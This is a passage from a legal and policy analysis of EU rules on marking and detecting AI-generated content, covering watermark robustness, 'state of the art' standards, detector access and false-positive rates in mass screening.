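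Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) summarises the requirement for clients as a "durable" disclosure. Courts may well end up applying it that way, but "durable" and "extraordinarily difficult to remove" are different standards, because something can withstand ordinary wear and still be easy to remove deliberately.

### Robustness in 43 bills and laws

California's vagueness is typical. Fábrega and colleagues collected 43 bills and laws on AI marking and disclosure from January 2022 to January 2025. Nearly all came from the US Congress and state legislatures, and the set also included the EU's AI Act. Seven had become law. Two researchers coded the texts separately and agreed closely.

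Only ten of the 43 texts mention robustness, and none of the ten specifies which changes a mark must survive. An Illinois bill, for example, called for disclosures that were permanent or hard to remove. No text mentions any other technical property, such as error rates or resistance to forgery, although a mark that often flags human work as AI output could do more harm than one that is easy to remove.

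Six of the ten require marks to be as robust as is technically feasible. Fábrega and colleagues see two problems with this. The standard changes whenever the technology improves, so a provider cannot know how long its system will comply. Robustness also can't be measured on a single scale. One image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, while another does the reverse. Neither is more robust overall, so a legislator who wants the "most robust" mark has to decide which operation matters more.

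Making a watermark more robust can also lower the quality of the output. The researchers note that the most robust visible watermark would hide the whole picture. They doubt that any legislature intends this or that a court would order it, but the legal texts do not specify how much quality to sacrifice for robustness.

Seven texts would ban removing disclosures, and only one, a bill in Ohio, limits the ban to people who want to conceal that AI made the content. The others could cover someone who compresses an image or uses software that tidies the spaces in a document. They could also cover researchers who remove marks to test their strength, and without such research nobody could check a provider's claim that its marks are robust.

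The study ends in January 2025 and excludes China, so it does not cover the later European texts or the Chinese standard. Its criticism of general wording still applies to Article 50(2), and the Code addresses that criticism only partly, because it names operations but does not set levels. The study suggests that laws could state the desired properties broadly and let standards bodies specify them.

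### How editing weakens a text watermark

A standards body setting a robustness level for text would need to know how quickly editing weakens the signal. Delbianco and colleagues work this out for the case where an editor who doesn't know the key replaces tokens at random.

Each token's score depends partly on the few tokens before it. Let h be the number of those preceding tokens, four in SynthID-Text, and let δ be the share of tokens that the editor replaces. A score keeps its tilt towards the watermark only if the editor has left alone both that token and the h tokens before it. The chance of this is

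(1 − δ)^(h+1)

When h is 4, replacing one token therefore spoils up to five scores, its own and those of the next four tokens. If the editor replaces a tenth of the tokens, about 59% of the signal survives (0.9⁵). If the scheme looked back only one token, 81% would survive.

In the earlier example, a passage of 200 tokens contained 120 favoured tokens, 20 more than expected by chance, and had a z-score of 2.83. After the editor replaces a tenth of the tokens, the expected excess falls to 20 × 0.59, or 11.8. The standard deviation is still 7.07, so the z-score falls to about 1.67, well below the 2.33 threshold that the passage exceeded before the edit.

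The detector has to count all 200 scores because it can't identify the roughly 118 that survive intact. The other 82 add noise but no signal. Leaving them out, as if the text were a clean passage of 118 tokens, would give a standard deviation of 5.43 and an inflated z-score of 11.8/5.43, or 2.17.

The error becomes serious for long texts. In the researchers' simulation, the shortcut overstated how much editing a watermark could tolerate by a factor of 1.8 to 2. An edit counted as tolerable if the detector still found 95% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate. At 4,000 tokens, the shortcut put the limit at 36% of tokens replaced, while the true limit was about 20%. The true limit was about 14% at 2,000 tokens and about 8% at 1,000. A provider could use the shortcut in good faith and report about twice its mark's actual robustness.

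Delbianco and colleagues also replace the usual yes-or-no threshold with a more cautious procedure. Their detector compares a disputed text's score with the scores of texts known to be marked and texts known to be unmarked, then classifies the evidence as supporting a watermark, not supporting one, or inconclusive. They set it to wrongly flag at most about 1% of unmarked texts as marked and to wrongly rule out at most about 10% of marked ones.

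With 10% of tokens replaced, this detector left two thirds of marked 200-token texts inconclusive, but it confirmed the watermark in 90% of marked 3,200-token texts. Heavier editing led to more inconclusive results rather than more false accusations. For 1,600-token texts, the share confirmed fell from 88% with no editing to 3% with 40% of tokens replaced, while false accusations never exceeded 1.7%.

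The procedure works only if the comparison texts resemble the disputed one. The detector wrongly ruled out a mark in 80% to 99.8% of marked texts when 15% of their tokens had been replaced but the comparison samples were unedited. A provider that tests only fresh output from its own system would make the same mistake. Inconclusive results were also more common for predictable text. At 1,600 tokens and 15% replacement, they made up about 5% of results for the less predictable of two kinds of text and 52% for the more predictable one.

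The paper therefore proposes that providers issue a robustness certificate before release. It would list the model and detector versions, the languages, lengths and types of text tested, and the error rates after each named operation. It would also state the conditions in which the mark fails. Each later detector result would be a signed report with a hash of the text, the three-way answer and a note of whether the text falls within the tested conditions. The provider would have to test again after changing the model or the detector. The certificate would have no official status and would create no presumption of compliance.

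This is a better account of "robust" than any statute offers. Regulators could sensibly adopt the method, but not its figures, which come from a simplified, single-round watermark applied to artificial word probabilities. The formula covers only replaced tokens, so providers would have to test insertions, paraphrase and translation directly. SynthID-Text uses evidence from many rounds, so it may need shorter passages than the simulation suggests.

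### Three clauses tested

A legislature that wanted to replace the bare word "robust" could write an absolute standard:

> A provider shall ensure that nobody can remove its marks.

This clause is short, but no provider could comply with it. Apart from the impossibility theorem, someone can always crop a picture to a single patch of sky or shorten an essay to one sentence. If every provider is in breach, the regulator chooses whom to punish, and providers have no legal reason to build a better mark. Adding "as far as technically feasible" would make compliance possible, but the clause would then be close to California's and equally unclear about how difficult removal must be, and for whom.

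A numerical profile is more demanding to write:

> For text of at least 2,000 tokens, the detector shall find the mark in at least 95% of marked passages after random replacement of 10% of tokens, and shall wrongly report a mark in no more than 1% of unmarked passages.

An annex could contain similar lines for images, sound and video. Providers would know what to build, and an inspector could check it. On the simulation's less predictable text, a watermark would pass this test at 2,000 tokens, where it tolerates about 14% replacement, but would fail at 1,000. The paper's formula gives a minimum length of about 1,250 tokens, and tightening the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to nearly 1,800.

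The clause has two problems. Under the same formula, the more predictable text in the simulation would need about 5,100 tokens to pass, so the same watermark could pass on short stories and fail on standard contracts. The annex would therefore have to specify the test material as well as the length. It would also leave out most chat messages and reviews. Even without editing, the simulated watermark needs about 440 tokens to reach 95% detection, more than twice the length at which the Code's watermarking duty begins.

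Numbers in a law also become outdated. An audio test written around MP3 compression would have passed watermarks that a neural codec erases. Providers would tune their marks to the operations in the annex and neglect the rest, so someone would have to keep revising the list.

This kind of clause works poorly against attackers, who do not restrict themselves to the listed operations. A legislature could instead specify how much effort a mark must withstand, such as an hour's attempt on an ordinary laptop to remove it without visibly damaging the content. But attackers can do more with an hour on a laptop each year. For text, an hour is already too much to require, because paraphrasing takes seconds.

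The remaining option is a duty to test and publish:

> A provider shall test its marks against listed operations and known attacks, publish the error rates by content type, length and language, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the detector.

Any provider can comply with a rule that requires it to publish its detection rates, including one whose product writes short answers that nobody can mark reliably. The weakness is that a provider could publish a rate of zero and still be within the law. Publication would create some pressure, because a company that detects 40% of its marked images after they are uploaded would struggle to defend that figure beside a rival's 95%. Misleading figures would be easy to expose if the provider also gave independent researchers access to a detector.

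Publishing failures might help attackers choose a method, but the risk is modest if the results are error rates and not instructions. Academic researchers already publish similar findings. Delbianco and colleagues would keep the keys and attack details out of the public certificate and let an independent assessor see more.

The Code comes close to this clause but does not require publication. Signatories must test before release and regularly afterwards, and document how they comply. Authorities can obtain the documentation on a reasoned request, but customers, journalists and competing providers have no right to see it.

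One law can apply the clauses to different problems. A numerical floor suits ordinary processing of images, conventional audio compression and long texts, where good marks have been shown to survive and an inspector can repeat the test. For short texts and deliberate attacks, where no defensible floor exists yet, a legislature can require testing and publication of the results, and add a floor when the results support one.

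## "Technically feasible" and "state of the art" as legal duties

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as this is "technically feasible", taking into account cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider whose marks do badly in a robustness test can therefore still argue that nobody could have done better. The strength of that argument depends on whether the limit is what most engineers already accept, what the best available technique achieves, or what researchers know to be possible.

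### The Kalkar decision

German judges distinguished between these standards in a dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder power station at Kalkar, and the owner of a nearby farm sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of "existing scientific knowledge and technology". An administrative court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for something so dangerous. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the vague wording and explained what other wording a legislature could have chosen.

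A law can refer to generally recognised technical rules. An agency or court then only has to find out what most practising engineers think, but the rules lag behind new technology. A law can instead refer to the state of the art, which includes techniques that are not yet generally recognised or proven in practice. This keeps the law more current, but officials must settle disputed technical facts. The Atomic Energy Act went further and referred to scientific knowledge. According to the full judgment, if engineers cannot yet build a precaution that science shows to be necessary, the authority must refuse the licence.

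The court also rejected the idea that the constitution required fixed safety figures. It reasoned that rigid rules would hold back technical development and so reduce protection. Flexible wording leaves what the court called a "regulatory deficit", which officials and judges have to remedy case by case.

Kalkar does not bind anyone interpreting EU law, but it is a useful comparison for marking. The court held that the acceptable probability of an accident must fall as the possible harm gets worse. An unmarked essay does far less harm than a reactor accident, so a legislature can reasonably choose a lower standard for marks. In Germany an authority had to judge the reactor's precautions before anyone could build it, whereas Article 50 does not require a licence for a chatbot. The provider first decides for itself what the state of the art requires, and an authority may check later.

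### Where the AI Act's wording belongs

The phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" mixes two of the court's standards. This is clearest in the German version of Article 50(2), which combines *Stand der Technik*, the court's term for the state of the art, with *allgemein anerkannt*, the words used in German law for generally recognised rules. Read literally, the phrase means the best available technique, once enough people have accepted it.

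In its Guidelines, the European Commission interprets "state of the art" in much the same way, as a developed stage of technical capability based on consolidated findings and "accepted as good practice in technology". It need not include research that is still experimental or immature. This standard is close to accepted practice, but the Commission adds that providers must keep adapting their marks as the technology improves.

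A chatbot provider's duties regarding signed metadata for plain text depend on the legal standard. C2PA, the coalition behind Content Credentials, has extended its format to unformatted text, and developers have published tools that attach a record to individual sentences. These records are still easy to lose or remove. Under a scientific-knowledge standard, the provider would have to justify ignoring the technique. If the law required the best available technique, an authority would have to test whether it works well enough. Under the Commission's definition, the provider can wait because nobody yet treats the technique as good practice.

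"Generally acknowledged" could also mean either that most companies use a technique or that most experts consider it sound. The Kalkar court described generally recognised rules as the majority opinion among practising engineers, which fits the second meaning. The same reading of the AI Act would be sensible, since otherwise companies could keep a good technique out of the state of the art by declining to use it.

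### A comparison with data security law

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied a similar formula since 2018. Organisations that handle personal data must secure it to a level "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature and purposes of their processing, and how likely and serious any harm would be.

The words "generally acknowledged" do not appear there, so a data protection authority can point to a security measure that is effective and on sale, even if few firms have adopted it.

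The two articles also treat risk differently. Article 32 requires more where the risk is higher, so a hospital has to do more than a bakery with a mailing list. Article 50(2) does not mention risk, so it does not require the maker of a voice-cloning tool to mark its output more robustly than the maker of a recipe app. The Commission considers risk only as a reason for doing less, as with car navigation systems whose output cannot leave the vehicle.

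The marking duty may be stricter in one respect. Both laws only ask companies to take the state of the art "into account", which normally means that a company must consider it but may have good reasons to fall short. But the Guidelines state that Article 50(2) requires solutions that "align with" the generally acknowledged state of the art, which makes it a minimum rather than a factor to weigh. The Commission's interpretation is defensible, since a provider could otherwise study the best technique and then ignore it, but it goes further than the text. A provider with a weak mark could reasonably contest it in court.

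### Feasibility, cost and company size

According to the European Commission, a technique is feasible if a provider can implement it for the relevant type of content with currently available technology and engineering practices. Providers do not have to use techniques that nobody has yet developed or put on the market. A technique that one company keeps for its own products is therefore not available to its competitors, however well it works. Providers cannot use this excuse for text watermarking, because Google has published code for SynthID-Text.

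Under the Guidelines, feasibility is judged "within the specific technical architecture and operational environment concerned". This is fair to a provider whose system runs offline on a phone, where a secret key is hard to protect. But providers choose their architecture, and the Guidelines do not address a company that designs its product so that marking is difficult and then argues that marking is not feasible. An authority could close this gap by asking whether the company had a reason for the design other than avoiding the mark.

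The Commission compares cost with the benefit to the public. A provider has to show both that an extra mark would add little to people's ability to recognise AI content and that its cost would be out of proportion to that gain.

The costs of marking text seem too low for this argument to succeed often. SynthID-Text barely slows the model down. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study that the Commission procured, Puccetti (2026) judged the cost of watermarking limited and the cost of metadata negligible compared with running the model. The metadata rating assumes that someone else has already built the infrastructure for issuing and checking signatures, which Puccetti did not price. The study estimates the cost of detection from three AI companies' list prices in April 2025, when reading a token cost roughly 30% as much as writing one. This is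 a high estimate for a watermark like SynthID-Text, whose basic detector doesn't run the language model. Puccetti rates logs as more expensive than watermarks.

Because feasibility is judged objectively, a start-up with four employees has to meet the same standard as Google. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* simplifies compliance for small and medium-sized firms, but mostly in paperwork and staff training, and the marking rules are the same for everyone. Small firms benefit more from being allowed to rely on their model supplier's marks and test results, though they remain responsible if either turns out to be inadequate.

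### The Code's two-layer rule

Measure 1.1 of the Code turns the state of the art into a specific rule. Signatories must apply at least two layers of marking, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, to images, audio, video, and text in a file format such as PDF. The rule applies only "so long as" no single technique can meet all four requirements of Article 50(2). If one ever can, the rule would lapse without an amendment to the Code.

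There are two exceptions. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer on a web page, needs only a watermark. The Code requires this watermark above 200 tokens, though it acknowledges that the watermark may be less reliable on such text than on very long text. Closed products like the car navigation system also need only one layer, and if that layer is metadata, the Code's robustness measure does not apply.

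The Code's exception for free-form text under 200 tokens seems broader than the exclusion in the Commission's Guidelines. The Guidelines exclude very short outputs from the marking duty, but their examples are single words, image captions and labels. A 120-word chatbot reply is much longer than those, so the duty seems to cover it. Yet the reply is under 200 tokens, so a signatory can follow the Code and leave it unmarked. Read literally, Article 50(2) does not allow providers to omit the mark altogether on grounds of feasibility. The drafters had good reason to set a threshold, since a watermark in so short a text would rarely be detectable. But Article 50(2) does not supply a justification for the exception, so it has to come from proportionality or common sense.

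A signatory may also replace the two layers with another technique, possibly a single one, but must prove to the market surveillance authorities that the alternative achieves "at least the same, if not superior" robustness, reliability, effectiveness and interoperability. The proof should use recognised evaluation methods and benchmarks. None exist yet, so for now the signatory may use its own documented tests, which the authorities can review.

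This route is hard to use because a company that wants to show its new watermark is as good as two layers needs a detection rate for two layers, and the Code doesn't give one. The company could test the watermark against its own previous marks instead, but that test would be easier to pass for a company whose previous marks were poor.

Measure 4.2 applies the same interim arrangement to all testing. Until the EU's AI Office endorses benchmarks, after consulting the AI Board and a task force set up under the Code, signatories test against "internal benchmarks and industry best practices". The tests must reflect real-world use. Signatories may, but need not, invite independent experts to attack their marks or run the tests in a regulatory sandbox (a scheme in which an authority oversees trials of a new system). For now, each signatory chooses the test, runs it and reports the result. Authorities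 can ask for the documentation, but they would have trouble comparing results from companies that measured different things.

### The evidence for two layers

The Code relies on the premise that no single marking technique is good enough. Two reviews of the research on text support this premise, although they define the legal requirements differently from each other and from the Commission.

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) groups text watermarks by the stage at which they are added, from the model's training data to its choice of each word. It rates each group on whether the mark is hard to erase, hard to copy, easy to detect and easy to implement, and whether it harms text quality. No group does well on all of these criteria.

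The main trade-off he describes is in how many preceding tokens a watermark uses to score the next one. Using fewer helps the mark survive rewording, but it also makes it easier for an outsider who collects marked text to work out the pattern and forge it. A provider can choose a balance between resistance to rewording and resistance to forgery, but cannot maximize both.

Souverain concluded that no method meets all four legal criteria, but he rated the methods on only three, leaving out interoperability because he found no evidence on it. He also took "effective" to include the quality of the model's writing, which the Commission's later definition leaves out. His conclusion probably holds under that definition too, because every method had some weakness in robustness or detection. But he based his ratings on other people's experiments, which used different models, text lengths and error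 rates.

Puccetti rated five ways of marking or detecting text on several five-point scales. The table shows some of the ratings, where 5 is best.

| Method | Survives editing | Works across subjects | Hard to imitate | Works across providers | Cheap to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical watermark | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Mark built into the model's parameters | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Signed metadata | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
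| Provenance log | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Guessing from the text's style, without a mark | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Metadata gets the best possible score for resisting imitation and the worst for surviving editing. Watermarks score in the middle or slightly above it on every criterion. These scores suggest using the two together, which Puccetti recommends for most applications.

These numbers are one researcher's reading of the literature, and the Commission does not vouch for them. The watermark's score for editing looks too high. Puccetti defined that scale for texts of around two hundred words, but Nemecek and colleagues' detector missed most 200-token passages that had not been edited at all. Puccetti also counts real-world use as the strongest evidence that a method is sound, and very few text marks were in real-world use when he wrote.

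There is less evidence that two layers are strong enough than that one is too weak. The metadata's signature would expose any change to the text, but Puccetti points out that somebody can discard the metadata and then alter the meaning of the watermarked text. So the Code's two layers protect better against loss of a mark than against forgery.

The studies also fit the Code awkwardly, because both deal with text and the Code accepts a single layer for free-form answers, the most common kind of AI text. They give no direct support for the Code's rule on images, audio and video. The European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026) lists companion studies on audio and on images and video. Even without those, there is a clear case for two layers on an image, because each makes up for a weakness of the other.

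Puccetti also suggests varying the method by use, with metadata for sensitive documents such as medical reports, a watermark for a shop's customer service chatbot, and marks built into the parameters of open-weight models. The Code would require both metadata and a watermark for a medical report issued as a PDF. This uniform rule is easier to enforce because an inspector does not first have to decide what kind of application a chatbot is. However, it may require watermarks on text where a changed word matters most, though SynthID-Text reduces that concern because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

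### Who sets the bar

If "generally acknowledged" means accepted practice, companies can influence the standard by what they choose to do. In 2025 Google was marking its chatbot's text, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not, so a company could have met such a standard without marking its text.

Most of the best-known providers have signed the Code's commitment to watermarking, so a court looking for accepted practice will now find it there. The Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão's *European Commission confirms the Code of Practice as an appropriate instrument* reports that the Commission gave a favourable opinion on 8 July 2026, four weeks after the Code's publication, and that the AI Board endorsed the Code the next day. The Commission's Guidelines treat a code that has passed this assessment as aligned with the state of the art.

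This is an achievement, but it could keep the standard from rising. The drafters discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers, and a threshold that suits those providers now will later look like the state of the art because everyone follows it. Companies also have mixed incentives to improve their watermarks. Once a provider publishes a more robust watermark, the technique is available, and authorities may expect that provider and its rivals to use it. Some companies will prefer not to raise expectations. Others will hope to sell their technique or see it become the standard, and Google has an obvious interest in that outcome because it is extending SynthID to other companies.

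Tying the duty to scientific knowledge would remove the industry's influence but create worse problems. Souverain thinks marks built into a model's parameters are the most promising direction for research. These marks tend to survive compression of the model, but several become harder to detect after someone merges the model with another or trains it further, as people commonly do with open-weight models. Puccetti reports that watermarks anyone can check with a public key, without learning how to forge them, are less robust than watermarks with secret keys. A provider obliged to use the best scientifically known method would have to choose between an easily checked mark and a durable one, without legal guidance on which counts as better.

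Researchers also disagree. Puccetti cites experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which text watermarks could resist the attack that Zhang and colleagues built to support their impossibility theorem. Both results can be right, since a theorem about what is possible does not guarantee that a particular attack will work. An authority applying a scientific-knowledge standard would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

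The Kalkar rule, which forbids an activity when nobody can yet build the precautions it requires, would be even harsher. Applied to marking, it would forbid a chatbot from giving short answers, because no known technique marks them reliably. Such a ban might be right for a reactor, but banning a chatbot's short answers would do far more damage than leaving them unmarked.

The best available technique is therefore the most sensible standard, provided that someone other than the providers decides what it is and publishes the decision. EU law offers several ways to do that.

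### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. For many products, a manufacturer that follows one is legally presumed to conform, a benefit the Code does not provide. Article 40 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, extends this presumption to the requirements on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but not to Article 50. A standard for marking would therefore be good evidence of the state of the art, which under Article 50(2) "may be reflected in relevant technical standards", but following it would not create a presumption of conformity.

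Standards suit interoperability best, because unless providers agree on a common method, a newsroom has to check with each of them separately. The Code notes that established standards so far exist only for signed metadata, and commits signatories to adopt others as they emerge. The European Commission accepts providers' own detectors temporarily, until harmonised standards exist along with a shared means of detection that does not depend on any one provider.

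Standards are less suited to robustness. Standards bodies work by consensus, and the companies with the most engineers to spare tend to do most of the drafting, so the result is usually close to accepted practice. The process is also slow. European bodies missed the original April 2025 deadline for the high-risk AI standards. A watermark standard written at that speed might describe attacks that people no longer use.

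### Official benchmarks and review dates

A benchmark endorsed by the AI Office could arrive sooner, because it only needs to specify how to test a mark, and providers can choose the design. It would also fix the Code's route for alternative techniques by defining the performance a new watermark would need to match. The MarkLLM toolkit already lets researchers compare several text watermarks on robustness, detectability and quality, according to Souverain.

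The benchmark's independence would depend on who writes it. The Code invites signatories to develop public benchmarks and reference datasets themselves, with a task force as the forum. They should be involved because they know the technology best and hold the keys, but they would then be helping to design their own test. The AI Office should at least choose the test material itself and keep part of it secret, so that providers can't tune their marks to it. A benchmark also leaves open what score is good enough, and numerical profiles for robustness raise other difficulties.

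The Guidelines require providers to adapt "continuously" as the state of the art evolves, "in a timely and proportionate manner". A provider cannot tell from this wording when an improved watermark becomes compulsory, and an authority cannot easily show that a provider waited too long. If the AI Office instead published the expected level every two years, a provider that met it would know that its marks were adequate until the next review and would have time to plan their replacement.

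Evidence in this field goes out of date quickly, which is an argument for short review intervals. Puccetti finished his manuscript in January 2026, and the European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (2026) dates from October 2025. Both were months old when the Commission published them in May. A new attack can still defeat a mark the week after a scheduled review, so the AI Office would need the power to bring the next review forward.

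### Best available techniques in pollution law

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive, which covers large factories and power stations, has the most developed system for deciding the best technique. It defines "available" techniques as those developed on a scale that allows an industry to use them under economically and technically viable conditions. A technique counts even if no plant in the country uses it, as long as operators can reasonably obtain it. This definition amounts to the Kalkar court's middle standard plus a cost test.

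The Commission organises an exchange of information between governments, industry and environmental groups for each sector. The results are published in a reference document, which describes the techniques in use and what plants achieve with them, and lists emerging techniques separately. The Commission then adopts the document's conclusions as a binding decision, including the range of emissions that a plant using the best techniques should achieve. Authorities must set permit limits that keep plants within this range. They may allow more pollution only if the plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the environmental benefit. Existing plants generally have four years to comply.

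The strength of the system is that the best performers set the level. Suppose, hypothetically, that five providers submit their image marks to the same test, and after an ordinary upload their detectors find 97%, 95%, 93%, 80% and 60% of the marked images. Four of the five reach 80%, so 80% could be considered accepted practice. A reference document based on the best performers would set the range at 93–97%, and the two weaker providers would have to improve or show why their product is different. They could hardly argue that nobody could have done better, because three providers already had.

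Marks differ from industrial emissions in ways that would complicate the transfer. Emissions are measured in accepted units, but marks can't be compared without a common benchmark. Factories can describe their filters openly, while a detailed public account of a watermark may help people defeat it, so a reference document would have to report results and withhold some of the methods. Unlike emissions, marks are also subject to deliberate removal. As attack tools spread, the best detection rate after removal attempts could fall from one review to the next, and the AI Office would then have to lower the required level or wait for a better mark.

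The pollution directive's target of updating each reference document about every eight years is also much too slow for marking, since SynthID-Text has been in Gemini only since 2024. A reference document for marking could be far shorter, perhaps a few pages of test results for each type of content every two years. The AI Office could begin with images, where several providers already have working watermarks to compare, and leave short text on the list of emerging techniques until somebody can mark it reliably.

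## What "detectable" requires: detectors, errors and access

A watermark is useless to a reader who cannot check for it. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires output to be detectable as well as marked, so a company that watermarked every picture but offered no detector would still breach it. The detectability requirement matters most for secret-key watermarks, because outsiders depend on the provider's detector to check for them.

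Even a good detector may not inform the people who come across the content. Article 50(5) requires providers to give people the information clearly, and no later than their first exposure. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark and won't run a detector without knowing that one exists. The criticism is fair, because private users do not have to label what they send. A detector therefore mainly helps people whose job is to check, such as journalists, investigators and platform staff.

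The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* counts marking as effective when people can access and understand a detection result. It does not quantify this and lets signatories decide whether to test it on a panel of users. Puccetti's study for the European Commission (2026) treats accessibility as a separate requirement, defined as how easily people can verify a mark and interpret the result correctly.

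### The Code's detection duties

Under Commitment 2 of the Code, signatories must supply a detector for every kind of mark they apply. They can release software, run an online service, or publish a specification from which anyone can build a detector. Most will probably choose an online service for a secret-key watermark, since anyone who had the software could try to extract the key.

The detector must be free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if the service is expensive to run. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups never pay, and no signatory may limit how many checks they make.

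If the public may see the content, it must have access to the detector. The Code makes an exception for watermarks in free-form text, because their detectors are less reliable and could mislead people. Signatories may restrict these detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, who are largely the same people who never pay for access.

This exception is for unreliable detectors, so a provider could not use it to restrict access to an accurate text detector just because it feared attacks. The restriction must end once better detectors become the state of the art, but the Code gives no date. The list of experts is also questionable because it is based on occupation, so a school qualifies even if none of its teachers understands false-positive rates.

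Each result must show whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. On request, the provider must supply a digitally signed copy of the result with a hash of the submitted content, an identifier for the detector and a timestamp. A newspaper can then prove months later what result a file got, even though the provider deleted the upload immediately. The Code does not require the signed copy to include the score, the threshold or the error rate, so a judge may not be able to tell a strong result from a borderline one.

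A provider may retire a detector if the replacement performs at least as well and still recognises older marks. A provider that changes its watermark key will therefore have to keep the old key. If a provider closes down without a replacement detector, the existing one goes to the authorities, and the public can no longer check old content.

### Interoperability by 2 February 2027

Somebody with a suspicious file rarely knows which company's system made it. Measure 3.4 of the Code therefore requires detectors to work across providers. Since August 2026, signatories have had to use established metadata standards and publish instructions for reaching their other detectors. By 2 February 2027 they must also adopt at least one of four solutions:

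| Route | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Common query method | One tool sends the content to each provider's detector through a standard interface | Every extra detector adds its own false alarms |
| Public signpost | The content carries an openly readable sign that shows which detector to use | Short text has little room for a second mark |
| Shared detector | A group of signatories runs one detector, which any other signatory may join | Members have to trust the group with technical secrets |
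| Another solution | Anything that achieves comparable interoperability | The Code does not define "comparable" |

The solution must not weaken the other watermarks in the content, and it must include safeguards against misuse.

The risk of the false alarms in the first row grows with the number of detectors a tool queries. If it queries 20, each with an independent false-positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one wrongly reports a mark is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.05%, and at that stricter threshold it would miss more marked content. A signpost avoids this because the tool needs to query only one detector. The Code favours signposts where they exist, but only to reduce unnecessary traffic.

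### What a flag is worth

Suppose an education authority runs 10,000 homework answers of 200 tokens each through one provider's detector, and 1,000 of them carry that provider's watermark. At this length, Nemecek and colleagues measured a true-positive rate of 39% with the false-positive rate set at 1%. At those rates, the detector would correctly flag 390 answers and wrongly flag 90 of the 9,000 unmarked ones, so about four flags in five would be correct.

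If only 100 answers carry the mark, the same detector correctly flags 39 answers and wrongly flags 99. More than seven in ten accusations based on these flags would then be against pupils whose answers have no mark.

Finding more of the marked texts does not solve this. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive target. In the second case, it would correctly flag 80 answers but still wrongly flag 99. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the wrong flags to about ten, but the detector would miss more marks.

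A flag multiplies the odds that a text carries the mark by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 39 here. When one answer in a hundred is marked, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 39 to 99, a probability of about 28%. If a teacher has good reason to suspect a particular answer and puts the odds of a mark at even, a flag raises them to 39 to 1, a probability of 97.5%. The same flag is therefore strong evidence about a single suspect text but poor evidence in mass screening.

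A clean result moves the odds much less. It multiplies them by 61%, the share of marked texts the detector misses, divided by 99%, the share of unmarked texts it correctly identifies as unmarked. The teacher who started at 50% would still put the chance of a mark at 38%.

That calculation covers only one company's mark. OpenAI warns developers that a "not detected" result does not rule out another company's model. It does not rule out OpenAI's own models either, because OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU and lets business customers who use its programming interface choose whether to turn the watermark on.

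### When the real error rate is higher than 1%

These calculations assume that the advertised false-positive rates are accurate. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven text detectors and three image watermarks and found that the advertised rates were often inaccurate.

The secret key is part of the problem. Many schemes guarantee a false-positive rate of 1% only as an average over all the keys a provider might draw, but a provider draws one key and uses it on everything. Suppose nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it. The average is 1%, but a provider that drew the tenth key would wrongly flag human writing at ten times the advertised rate.

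The remaining errors come from calibration. Some detectors set their threshold by scoring a sample of unmarked texts, and Dao and colleagues think the SynthID-Text detector in use does this. The method is sound only if the texts people later submit resemble the sample. When the researchers ran this detector on Python code, its false-positive rate exceeded the advertised rate with every key. On some kinds of content, the worst of the 1,000 keys they tried produced false-positive rates above 40%.

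OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, had an average false positive rate near 1%, but the rate was much higher for some keys. Dao and colleagues had to rebuild the textGrain detector from OpenAI's technical report, so the company's own version may do better. A provider can also test a key on a large body of human writing before adopting it, and discard it if it produces too many false positives.

The researchers propose a stricter threshold. Split the target rate α into two parts, α′ and δ, which add up to no more than α. The detector flags a text only if the chance of so strong a result in unmarked text is at most

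α′ × δ

Averaged over all keys, the rate of wrong flags is then at most α′ × δ. So at most a share δ of the keys can have a rate above α′, since otherwise the average would be higher. If α is 1%, split equally so that α′ and δ are each 0.5%, the threshold falls from one in 100 to one in 40,000.

Dao and colleagues report that most watermarks lose little detection power from this correction. Short texts would lose more. In the simplified scheme where 60% of a marked passage's tokens are favoured, the z-score needed rises from 2.33 to about 4.06, and the average marked passage reaches it after about 410 tokens instead of 136. The correction does not work for detectors calibrated on a sample, and the researchers advise against using those detectors wherever a wrong flag can do serious harm.

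Measure 3.2 of the Code could catch much of this problem. Signatories must measure accuracy on content of varied length, subject and kind, including content their own system did not make, and should avoid test material used in development. The measure would be more effective if it also required them to test the key they actually use. Published figures so far mostly cover missed marks. OpenAI reports detection rates for all 24 official EU languages at a 1% false-positive rate, ranging from 69.0% for Spanish to 42.2% for Romanian before it strengthens the weaker ones. A Romanian pupil would also want to know how often the detector flags Romanian text written by a person.

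### Pupils, authors and courts

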